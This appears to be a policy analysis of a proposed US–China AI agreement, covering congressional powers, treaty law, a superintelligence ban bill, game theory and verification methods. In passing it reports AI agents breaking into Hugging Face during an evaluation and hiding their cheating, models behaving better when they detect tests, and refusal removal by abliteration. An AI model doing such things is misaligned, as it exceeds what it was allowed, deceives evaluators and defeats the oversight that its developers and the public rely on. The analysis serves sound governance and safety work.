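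The known wording of Ansari's letter gives no argument for starting with many countries, but there is a reasonable case for it. Meeks and his colleagues made part of that case themselves when they noted that people can misuse a model far from where a company trained it. If only the United States and China tightened their rules, developers could move elsewhere and criminals could use models from other countries. Other countries also control parts of the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML makes machines used to manufacture AI chips, so an agreement that relied on tracking or limiting chips would need the Netherlands. A broad coalition could also begin work without waiting for Xi.

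A coalition can also penalize countries that stay out. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, began with about two dozen countries and the European Community. Its members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined. China joined in 1991. The comparison is imperfect because substitutes for the chemicals were becoming available, but nobody has a safe substitute for a more capable AI model. Large negotiations tend to produce vague texts, and many members of Congress would refuse to bind American companies to rules that China had not accepted. Amodei's plan also left authoritarian governments until last.

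The two routes can be combined. The United States and the Soviet Union proposed identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, and dozens of other countries signed the finished treaty the following year. Countries without nuclear weapons won concessions during the negotiations, including a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate in good faith on disarmament. However, France and China did not join until 1992.

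Which partners come first should depend on what the agreement is for. The United States and China could set up an incident channel between themselves, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that they had agreed to. A pause in frontier development would also have to involve China from the start, since neither country would stop alone for long. Keeping dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals would take many more countries, because one careless country could undo the others' work. Ansari's request was better suited to that last problem. Her signature on the Meeks letter suggests that she did not see a dialogue with China as competing with a global framework.

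### What Republicans would sign

No Republican signed the Meeks letter, and all 17 senators on the Van Hollen letter were Democrats. This does not prove that Republicans rejected the requests. The leaders of the Meeks letter held their positions as the minority's senior members, and the committee's Democratic office published it, so they may never have sought Republican support. The Trahan letter had seven Democratic and three Republican signatories. Five of the Democrats (Beyer, Jacobs, Lieu, Amo and Escobar) also signed the Meeks letter two days later. None of the Republicans did, though they were plainly worried about AI and used to working with these Democrats.

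Opposition to any talks with China does not explain the pattern well. Fitzpatrick co-led the Problem Solvers' letter, which asked for coordination with Beijing on testing and incident reporting. In a May letter, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, told Rubio, Bessent and other officials that AI was a "wholly appropriate" subject for their meetings with the Chinese that week (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). He praised their handling of security threats from advanced AI and mentioned Mythos in particular. Semafor also found that the debate over talks did not divide neatly by party.

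Republicans were more willing to sign when the aim was to deny China technology. Tom Cotton of Arkansas had introduced a bill that would require location tracking on advanced chips and make exporters notify the government if their chips were diverted or tampered with. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a similar bill 42–0 in March. According to Roll Call, Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, agreed to include Cotton's bill in a package of amendments to the annual defense bill.

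The package also included a bill from Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, cosponsored by fellow Republican Jim Risch and Democrats Schumer and Andy Kim. It would have the administration work with allied countries to keep chipmaking equipment from manufacturers in adversarial nations. If an ally did not adopt the controls, Washington would impose American export rules on that ally's companies. The Dutch government objected on ASML's behalf. So some Republicans were willing to have the United States lead a multinational effort, and even pressure its allies, if the purpose was to hold China back.

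This pattern continued through the autumn. In October, Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wrote to two senior administration officials about AI safety and cyber threats, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reported that seven of the 26 House members who founded an AI safety caucus in November were Republicans. One of them, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, became a co-chair with Beyer and George Whitesides, who both signed the Meeks letter. The caucus planned to promote "targeted" measures that would not endanger innovation. That month, two senior House Republicans also urged Trump to support low-cost American models against Chinese competition, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump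 to boost AI to counter China models*.

Republicans do not seem to have objected to the central idea in Ansari's draft. The Problem Solvers asked Trump for almost the same thing, with a Republican as co-leader. But they wrote as a bipartisan caucus and linked the request to American technological leadership and punishment for cyberattacks, which a Republican could defend to constituents. One named Republican is weak evidence, but it suggests that Ansari's request could have attracted a few more Republicans if someone else had sent it.

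## What the president and Congress can each do about an international agreement

The president negotiates with other governments, in person or through officials such as the secretary of state. The Supreme Court wrote in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), "Into the field of negotiation the Senate cannot intrude". Ansari and her colleagues therefore could not have opened the talks themselves, even with more signatures. A member of the House can go to Beijing and talk about AI, but cannot commit the United States to anything.

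If Trump had agreed to Ansari's request, he would have needed to choose a legal form for any deal he negotiated. The form determines who else must approve the deal and how easily the next president could leave it.

### Treaties

In American law a treaty is an international agreement that needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present, which is 67 votes if all 100 attend. After signing a treaty, the president sends it to the Senate, where the Foreign Relations Committee examines it before the full chamber votes. The Senate can attach conditions to its consent. If it consents, the president can ratify the treaty but does not have to. The House does not vote on treaties, so Ansari would have had no formal say over a treaty she had asked for.

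The Senate can approve a treaty quickly when enough senators support it, but negotiating one can take years. Sanders has compared AI diplomacy to Ronald Reagan's nuclear diplomacy with Mikhail Gorbachev (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles, in December 1987, after negotiations that began in 1981. The Senate approved it 93–5 the following May. Majorities that large have become rare. In 2012, 61 senators voted for a UN convention on the rights of disabled people, five fewer than it needed.

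A treaty binds the United States as a country, but it is not always enforceable against American companies. Some treaties take effect in American courts directly, while others need an act of Congress first. An AI treaty that provided for inspections and criminal penalties would almost certainly need such an act. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law requiring chemical companies to accept inspections until October 1998. A similar 18-month delay would be a serious problem for an AI agreement.

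The Constitution does not specify who can end a treaty. When President Jimmy Carter ended a defense treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater sued him, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without settling the question. Presidents have since left treaties on their own authority. Trump took the United States out of the INF Treaty in August 2019, after accusing Russia of violating it, even though 93 senators had voted to approve the treaty. Congress has tried to prevent this in one case, with a December 2023 law that forbids the president to leave NATO without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. It is uncertain whether courts would enforce that law.

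### Executive agreements

An executive agreement is an international agreement that the president concludes without a two-thirds Senate vote. Other countries can hold the United States to it just as they can to a treaty, but the president's authority for making it is different.

Congress sometimes authorizes an international agreement by ordinary majorities in both chambers, as it usually does for trade deals. Trump signed a trade agreement with Mexico and Canada in November 2018, Congress passed the legislation for it in January 2020, and the agreement took effect that July. An AI agreement approved this way would need far fewer senators' votes than a treaty, although opponents could still force supporters to find the 60 votes needed to end debate on most bills.

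A president can also act alone, and very quickly, by relying on existing laws or on the constitutional powers of the office. On 19 January 1981, the day before Carter left office, his administration concluded the agreement that freed the American hostages in Iran. It also affected companies by moving their claims against Iran out of American courts and into an international tribunal. The Supreme Court upheld this that summer, partly because Congress had long tolerated settlements of that kind.

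There is no such tradition for AI, so Trump would have had to rely mostly on existing statutes. These give the government some power, as when export controls made Anthropic suspend two models in the summer of 2026. But export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, and a judge might well doubt that they allow a president to stop a company from training a model in Texas for American customers. In 1952 the Supreme Court refused to let President Harry Truman seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

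A president can leave an agreement that an earlier president made alone, subject to any notice period in the text. Lawyers disagree about whether a president can leave an agreement that Congress approved. Even if he can, any law that Congress passed to carry it out normally stays in force until Congress repeals it.

### Political commitments and the duty to report

A political commitment is an international undertaking that is not legally binding. No one outside the executive branch has to approve it, so two leaders can make one within hours. The Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed in November 2023, is a political commitment. Such commitments impose no duties on companies, though governments can pass laws to carry them out or press companies to make matching promises. A political commitment would be enough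 to create an incident channel, since officials can take calls from other governments without new legislation.

A president can abandon a political commitment immediately without breaking international law. The Obama administration treated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a political commitment. During the negotiations, Tom Cotton and 46 other Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders, warning that the next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen" an agreement Congress had not approved. Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018.

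Congress has a right to see what the president has agreed to. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 originally required the State Department to send Congress the text of every binding agreement other than a treaty within 60 days of its taking effect. Since September 2023, amendments to the act have required the department to report new agreements every month to the leaders of both chambers and the two committees on foreign affairs, and to explain the legal authority for each one.

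The amendments extended this duty to some non-binding documents. The department must report a non-binding document if it is likely to have a significant impact on foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either committee asks about it in writing. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on House Foreign Affairs, could therefore require the department to report a non-binding AI deal with China by writing a letter, but Ansari could not. However, the law exempts non-binding documents that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies make under their own authorities, and an AI deal might well go through them. The department also reports a deal after the president has made it, and reporting does not give Congress a vote on it.

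### What happened to the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement shows what could happen to an AI agreement that a president joins alone. Governments adopted the text on 12 December 2015. Obama could not have won 67 votes for binding emissions targets in a Republican Senate, so his negotiators worked to keep such targets out of the agreement. On the last day, they found that the final draft said rich countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide targets, and they insisted on changing the word to "should".

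President Obama joined the Paris climate accord by executive agreement. The United States signed the accord on 22 April 2016 and formally accepted it on 3 September. It took effect on 4 November, four days before Trump won his first election.

Presidents have taken the United States out of the Paris climate agreement twice and back in once, all without a Senate vote. Trump announced the first withdrawal on 1 June 2017. A country could not give notice until three years after the agreement took effect, and leaving took another year after that, so the withdrawal became final on 4 November 2020, the day after the next presidential election. Joe Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, 20 January 2021, and the United States was a member again on 19 February. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on 20 January 2025. The three-year wait had already expired, so the process took only about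 a year, and the United States left again on 27 January 2026.

An AI agreement made the same way could begin within months, but other governments would have to assume the next president might end it. Xi would have particular reason to discount an American promise, since he faces no comparable election. He might insist that China receive its benefits early.

A long notice period would give limited protection, because a president can stop complying before it ends. Trump said in June 2017 that the United States would stop carrying out the Paris Agreement that same day, more than three years before it formally left. AI also changes faster than the climate, so a company could do a lot of dangerous work during a one-year notice period. If it trained a dangerous model in that time, a new president could rejoin the agreement but could not be sure of finding every copy of the model.

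Obama would probably have lost a Senate vote on the Paris Agreement, and winning one might not have protected it. The Senate approved the agreement's parent treaty, the UN climate convention, in 1992, but Trump also ordered a withdrawal from that in January 2026. An act of Congress that regulates companies directly gives better protection, because a president cannot repeal it by notifying the UN.

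Harold Koh, a Yale law professor who was the State Department's legal adviser under Obama, argued in 2018 that leaving an agreement should take as much participation by Congress as joining it did. Under that principle, a president would need Congress's participation to withdraw from an AI treaty, but could withdraw without Congress from an agreement that a president had made alone.

Two days after Gold's article, Koh returned to international agreements in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (2026). Koh and Walton argued that the technology leaders' warnings demanded urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Their argument supports the general direction of Ansari's request, but lawyers can do little until a government decides to negotiate.

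No one appears to have published a direct reply, but a related article appeared in the same outlet, Just Security, on 17 November. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argued that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. Restraint can still make sense if each can catch and punish cheating over many rounds, or if racing ahead alone would endanger the country that did it, since it would then gain nothing by cheating. Either way, each government needs some confidence that the other will keep its word, and an American president acting alone can offer that only until the end of his term.

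### The Sanders–Casar bill

Congress does not need a foreign partner to regulate American companies. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills by the day of Gold's article, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Casar, the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, had announced one of the most drastic bills on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, but had not yet released its text when Gold's article appeared. They released it on 23 September.

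Sanders and Casar presented the bill partly as a way to make AI companies keep their promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, cites Anthropic's 2023 statement that it would "pause the scaling" of new models if they outpaced its safeguards, and similar statements by OpenAI and Meta.

The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions, and a system needs to meet only one:

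- It matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or someone could easily modify it to do so.
- It is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

The performance test is much easier to meet than the usual one of far exceeding people at most tasks. A regulator who took "match" and "a broad range" literally could conclude that some frontier models of 2026 already qualified, so this version might permanently ban products that companies were already selling. The wording in the bill may be stricter, since *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) described its test as beating human performance in most domains or tasks.

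The bill would also temporarily pause work on advanced AI, which, according to Stan, it defines as systems trained on 10^25 or more operations. That isn't an especially large amount of computing by 2026 standards. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, which went on sale in 2022, could do that much in about a month at 40% of their top speed. The European Union uses the same number to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. This threshold is easy to check, but it measures how much computing went into a system rather than what the system can do, so developers can build more capable models below it as training methods improve.

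The pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules, which could take years. Even a president who disliked regulation would have a reason to staff the department quickly, because the industry would remain paused until he did.

After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to modify their own functions, deceive humans or help design weapons of mass destruction. Current models may already have some of these abilities. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent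 AI* (2026) reported that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had tried to hide their cheating.

People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a company or ending its right to do business.

The bill would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban on superintelligence through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. The new department would work on this with the State Department. Congress can declare such a policy, but presidents of both parties have treated orders to negotiate as advice. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. The companies' employees raised the same worry about slowing down alone in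 July. The sponsors' answer is to start the pause at home and negotiate at the same time. An American negotiator would be more convincing if American companies had already stopped.

Some employees of the companies supported the bill. Cappelletti quoted Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gave the sponsors credit but preferred a more measured approach. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in the Republican Congress, and neither chamber is known to have voted on it by early December. It will expire when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

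### Hearings, money and resolutions

Congressional committees can hold hearings without the president's approval. From January 2027, Democratic chairs will be able to ask the AI executives Ansari and her colleagues wanted to question in August to testify, and subpoena any who refuse. Getting evidence from the White House is harder, because a president can claim executive privilege and the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute officials who defy a subpoena.

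Congress also controls federal spending and has used that power to restrict diplomacy with China. In 2011 it barred NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral work with China without specific authorization. The science office still held some meetings, on Justice Department advice that Congress could not use funding to control the president's diplomacy. Congress's own auditors concluded that the office had broken the law. A funding condition is therefore better suited to obstructing talks than to starting them, and it requires a bill that the president signs or that Congress passes over his veto. Funding research on verification would be more useful, because negotiators could draw on it when a president wants a deal.

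A resolution that only states the opinion of one or both chambers does not go to the president and has no legal force, but the Senate can use one to warn him what it will reject. In July 1997 senators voted 95–0 against any climate agreement that set limits for rich countries alone. President Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol anyway, but Clinton never sent it to the Senate. Congress has a harder time pushing a reluctant president into talks. In May 1983 the House voted 278–149 to call for a mutual nuclear freeze with the Soviet Union. President Reagan opposed the measure, and there was no freeze.

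Unlike the House, the new Senate majority will also be able to delay Trump's nominees for ambassadorships and other posts until the administration agrees to negotiate. These delays would, however, leave fewer diplomats to negotiate.

### Ansari's November demands and the veto

The day after the Democrats' victory on 3 November, Ansari called for a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence. Voters mostly rejected AI data centers where they were on the ballot, but Tom's Hardware noted that much of the opposition was about utility bills and noise, so the Democrats' victory should not be treated as a mandate for her proposals.

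Her demands that day went well beyond the known wording of the September letter. She now wanted her own party to stop some development by law, and her post did not make this conditional on other countries. Her three demands closely match the main parts of the Sanders–Casar bill, although her post did not name it.

The House could pass such a bill by a simple majority. In the Senate it would probably need 60 votes to end debate, unless Democrats changed the rules, so it might never reach Trump. If it did, he could veto it until his term ends in January 2029. The day before Sanders and Casar released their bill, he told the UN that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call, so a veto seemed likely. Democrats could not use a treaty instead, because the Senate can consent only to treaties that the president has negotiated and sent to it.

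Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the members voting in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. If House Democrats held a bare majority of 218, they would need 72 Republicans to join them. The new House AI safety caucus started with seven Republicans. A caucus is an informal group that cannot approve bills or issue subpoenas, but Democrats could use this one to find out which rules Republicans would defend against their own president.

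Members of Congress who want AI rules might do better by attaching a narrow rule to a bill that Republicans badly want. Congress overrode only one of the ten vetoes in Trump's first term, his veto of the annual defense bill.

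## What a global framework for AI would have to contain

In the known wording of her draft, Ansari asks for a global framework but does not list its contents. If Trump had agreed, his negotiators would have had to decide what to put in it. In the ten weeks after Gold's article, other governments and the UN secretary-general published several partial answers.

### Why national rules may not be enough

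A government can do a lot about AI on its own. Congress needs no other country's agreement to require OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to pass safety tests, and even a country with no AI industry can keep unsafe products out of its market. But an AI agent that escapes from a company in one country can break into computers in any other, and the victims' government has no authority over that company.

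Competition makes this worse, because a government that fears falling behind has a reason to relax its own rules. On 23 September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that the world "cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety" (Jamaica Gleaner, *UN chief urges global AI cooperation*, 2026). People with quite different priorities share this worry. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compared four open letters on AI and found it in both the July statement by the companies' employees and a human rights letter signed mostly by people from developing countries.

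The United States and China may face a prisoner's dilemma, which a simple game can illustrate. Suppose each country chooses once between racing and holding back, which means training only models it can show to be safe. Each country scores the possible outcomes from 0 to 4. The first number in each cell is the American score.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
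| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States scores 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The United States does better by racing whatever China does, and the same is true for China. So both race and each scores 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back. An American law that slowed only American companies would lower the American score from 1 to 0 if China kept racing.

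An agreement that nobody can check doesn't help, since either country could sign it and race in secret. Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of detecting a cheater early enough for the other country to catch up. If they do, both countries race and score 1. If they don't, the cheater scores 4. Cheating on a partner that complies is then worth 2.5 on average, which is less than the 3 for complying.

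| | China complies | China cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **United States complies** | 3, 3 | 0.5, 2.5 |
| **United States cheats** | 2.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

More generally, if the chance of detection is *p*, cheating on a partner that complies is worth 4 − 3*p*, which is less than the 3 points from complying once *p* is above one third. If a country caught cheating loses another point, perhaps because other countries stop selling it chips, *p* only has to be above one quarter.

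Inspections make cooperation possible but do not guarantee it. If the United States expects China to cheat, it still does better by cheating too, scoring 1 instead of 0.5. If inspections have a 50% chance of catching cheating, the United States should comply only if it thinks China is more likely than not to comply. If they have a 90% chance, it should comply even if it thinks China is only 6% likely to do so. Good inspections can therefore make up for much of the trust that the two governments lack.

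The game assumes that inspectors catch a cheater in time. If a secret lead of a few months were decisive, the cheater might keep most of its 4 points after getting caught, and even certain detection would not deter it without a heavy penalty. The game also assumes that a country gains by racing alone. If racing alone instead carried a 5% chance of a disaster that the racing country would score at −20, it would be worth 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 20, or 2.8. A country that expected its rival to hold back would then do so too, without any inspectors. Martin and Kelly's argument for mutual restraint relies partly on a danger of this kind. But a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated, and expects to win the race, may not want an agreement at all.

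Real governments also choose more than once, so they can slow down a little, watch the other side and adjust, which makes cooperation easier. But a third country could undermine a deal between two others, and companies may race even when their governments don't want them to. The game is a good argument for verified limits among the few countries able to build frontier models, but not for including the other 190 or so. The case for including them depends on the risk of misuse.

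### The proposals of autumn 2026

On 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission, include Friedrich Merz of Germany, Mark Carney of Canada, Lawrence Wong of Singapore and William Ruto of Kenya. The appeal calls for companies to test models before release, governments to coordinate standards and share incident reports, and UN members to explore creating an international institution.

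*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by the next day. Without the United States and China, the signatories had no direct authority over most of the companies building frontier models. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week he wanted to broker a global agreement of his own during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies.

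French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the next attempt, on 9 November. Governments and companies signed the resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The declaration remained open to new signatories, and a day later the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omitted the company Sakana AI.

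Neither list includes Google, Meta or xAI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but neither the United States nor China signed. Still, the Paris Call list includes OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers whose own government did not sign.

The UN and the government of Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Xinhua's *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026) reported that more than 250 people from governments, companies, universities and other bodies attended. The summit focused mainly on countries that lack the means to judge AI systems themselves. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados argued that a country cannot protect its people if it cannot understand or regulate these systems. The final document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urged governments, companies and foundations to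 invest in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also wanted regional pools of shared AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

At the same summit, Guterres called on UN members to develop, within a year, a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management". He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for independent oversight. AFP's report in The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China competed for the lead. Guterres was due to leave office at the end of December, so his successor, whom UN members had not yet chosen, would have to pursue the idea. But governments had become much more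 interested in the subject. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reported that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at that year's General Assembly, compared with three in 2017.

| Part of a framework | UN leaders' call, 21 September | Paris Call, 9 November | Bridgetown summit, 23 November | Guterres's proposal, 23 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
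| Standards and red lines | Common standards; thresholds mentioned but not defined | Common evaluation framework; no shared risk limits | None reported | Shared safety measures |
| Testing | Mandatory before deployment, with independent evaluators | Independent evaluation "where appropriate" | Money and computing power that could help countries run tests | A testing regime |
| Incident reporting | Shared reports of serious incidents | Common classification and rapid alerts | None reported | Openness about incidents and near misses |
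| Verification | A task for a possible institution | Named as a priority, with no method | None reported | Independent oversight, with no method reported |
| Institution | UN members to explore creating one | Existing networks | Stronger institutions, especially in the Global South | Oversight body of unstated form |
| Consequences for breach | None | Clearer legal liability; no penalties | None reported | None reported |

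### Shared standards and red lines

Developers follow standards to measure and manage a risk, while a red line is a limit they must not cross. To draw a red line, scientists would describe a dangerous ability, such as guiding an untrained person through making a pathogen, and design a test for it. Governments would then agree on the test result at which a developer must stop, so that inspectors in Singapore and California could apply the limit in the same way.

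In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, proposed building a common baseline from existing documents. These include the OECD's AI principles, a G7 code of conduct and the technical standards that engineers already use. Reusing these would save time, but most of them set out principles and procedures, so negotiators would still have to agree on the limits.

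Governments have found it hard to agree on shared limits. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 nations and the European Union agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that their examples included models that evade human oversight or help non-state actors develop chemical or biological weapons. Two and a half years later, the Paris Call still had no shared limits, which is partly why the French safety group CeSIA called it weak. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched in September 2025 with support from more than 200 prominent people, called for an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). Governments had not concluded one with less than a month left before that deadline.

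The campaign cites biological weapons as a precedent. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons, but it has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons program for years after joining. This suggests that the campaign is right to want its prohibitions enforced.

Some dangerous abilities are also useful. A model that finds flaws in software can help a criminal break into a hospital's computers or help the hospital fix the flaws first, so banning the ability would take the tool away from both. Negotiators could instead restrict who may use such a model, but that rule would depend on the developer checking its customers and on nobody stealing the model.

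### Testing before release

The September call would make testing before release mandatory and give outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. In practice, a company would give them its safety records and a nearly finished model, preferably including a version without safeguards. The evaluators would try to make the model do dangerous things and compare the results with the agreed thresholds. A national regulator would then approve the release, approve it with conditions, or block it.

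Developers in Paris made a softer promise, to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves a lot to the developer's judgment. But the Paris signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format in a public repository. A small country without its own evaluators could then rely on tests done elsewhere, if it trusted the people who did them.

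That trust depends partly on who chooses and pays the evaluators. A company that can pick among several has an incentive to pick a lenient one. According to Pielemeier, more than 200 signatories to a September letter from a network of evaluators wanted the conditions for credible evaluation to be increasingly standardized, codified and enforced.

Even tests run honestly have limits. Evaluators can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but if they don't find one, they may not have looked in the right way. Models may also behave better when they detect a test, the problem Coxon had raised. After release, if the developer has published a model's weights, the numbers set during training, users can remove its refusals with a technique called abliteration. The Paris signatories acknowledged this risk but proposed no remedy.

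Testing before release also comes too late for some accidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a rule that applied only at release would not have prevented the break-in. A framework would need earlier checks, for example before a company starts a large training run or gives a new model access to its internal systems. The developers who signed in Paris made some progress by promising ways to shut models down during training and internal use.

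### Incident reporting

If a model escapes or causes serious harm, the developer would have to report it to its own government within a fixed time. The report would describe what the system did, how the developer found out and whether other companies might have the same weakness. The government would remove trade secrets and details useful to attackers, then share the report with its partners, who could look for similar activity in their own networks.

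The Paris signatories worked out incident reporting in more detail than the September signatories. They wanted to classify incidents the same way and share timely warnings of serious cyber incidents, failures of control and "precursor signals" of serious harm. They agreed to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help, so they had not decided who would receive the reports. Policymakers promised secure channels for whistleblowers, who may be the only source when a company wants to hide an accident.

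Governments have quickly set up an international system for reporting accidents before. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing in public for two days, until after workers at a Swedish power plant detected the radiation. By 26 September governments had adopted a convention requiring countries to give early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries, and it took effect a month later.

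A nuclear accident can send radiation across borders, where neighboring countries can measure it, but an AI accident doesn't. If a company is slow to notice an incident, as Anthropic was, or decides to keep quiet, other countries may see only an ordinary cyberattack. Developers would therefore have to keep detailed records of what their agents do, and someone outside the company would have to check those records.

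### Verification: what inspectors could check

The UN leaders wanted an institution that could "enable verification", but did not describe how it would work. The word "verification" seems to have been a late addition to the Paris declaration. Canada's version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent. The version in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published about an hour later, adds verification. Neither version explains how one government would check another.

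Researchers have gone much further, and most of their designs begin with chips. Frontier training takes thousands of specialized chips, and only a few factories can make the best ones. Those factories could give each chip a serial number, sellers could report every transfer, and inspectors could visit data centers to count the chips. But many chips are already missing from any such record. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. An agreement that included China would remove some of the reason for smuggling, but the inspectors would start with an incomplete inventory.

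Large data centers are easier to find than chips. With cooling and other equipment, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw roughly 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. That power turns into heat, and satellites can photograph the cooling equipment that removes it. The research group Epoch AI already uses these images and building permits to estimate the capacity of the largest AI data centers. Governments could do the same without asking permission, but the images don't show what the chips inside are doing.

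To find that out, inspectors would need the developer's cooperation. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after an earlier language model. Simplified a little, it works like this:

1. The developer declares a training run and keeps a record of the code, the data and the order in which the model saw the data.
2. During the run, the chips save occasional snapshots of the model and log a digital fingerprint of each, which the developer cannot alter later.
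3. Inspectors choose some chips at random and check that the fingerprints match the declared run.
4. They repeat short segments of the training on computers that both sides trust and compare the results.

Inspectors need to repeat only part of the run. If 5% of the segments in a record are false and inspectors repeat 60 segments chosen at random, they have a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment. The developer could keep its model and data inside the trusted computers, so that only the result of the comparison came out. This matters because neither the United States nor China would let a rival's inspectors take its best model.

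Inspectors would also have to account for the rest of the data center's time. A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours on somewhat restricted chips to train its V3 model in 2024. If the developer could not explain a tenth of the site's monthly chip-hours, those 7.2 million hours could hide two such runs.

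Some of the missing hours might have gone to serving customers, since developers use the same chips to train models and to run them. In *DiFR* (2025), Adam Karvonen and colleagues check which model is being run by comparing its output with that of a trusted copy given the same random seed, allowing for tiny numerical differences between machines. Their method reliably detected the substitution of a heavily compressed version of the model, using no more than 300 tokens, or fragments of text. An inspector could use something similar to confirm that chips were serving the declared model, but would still need to know about every chip.

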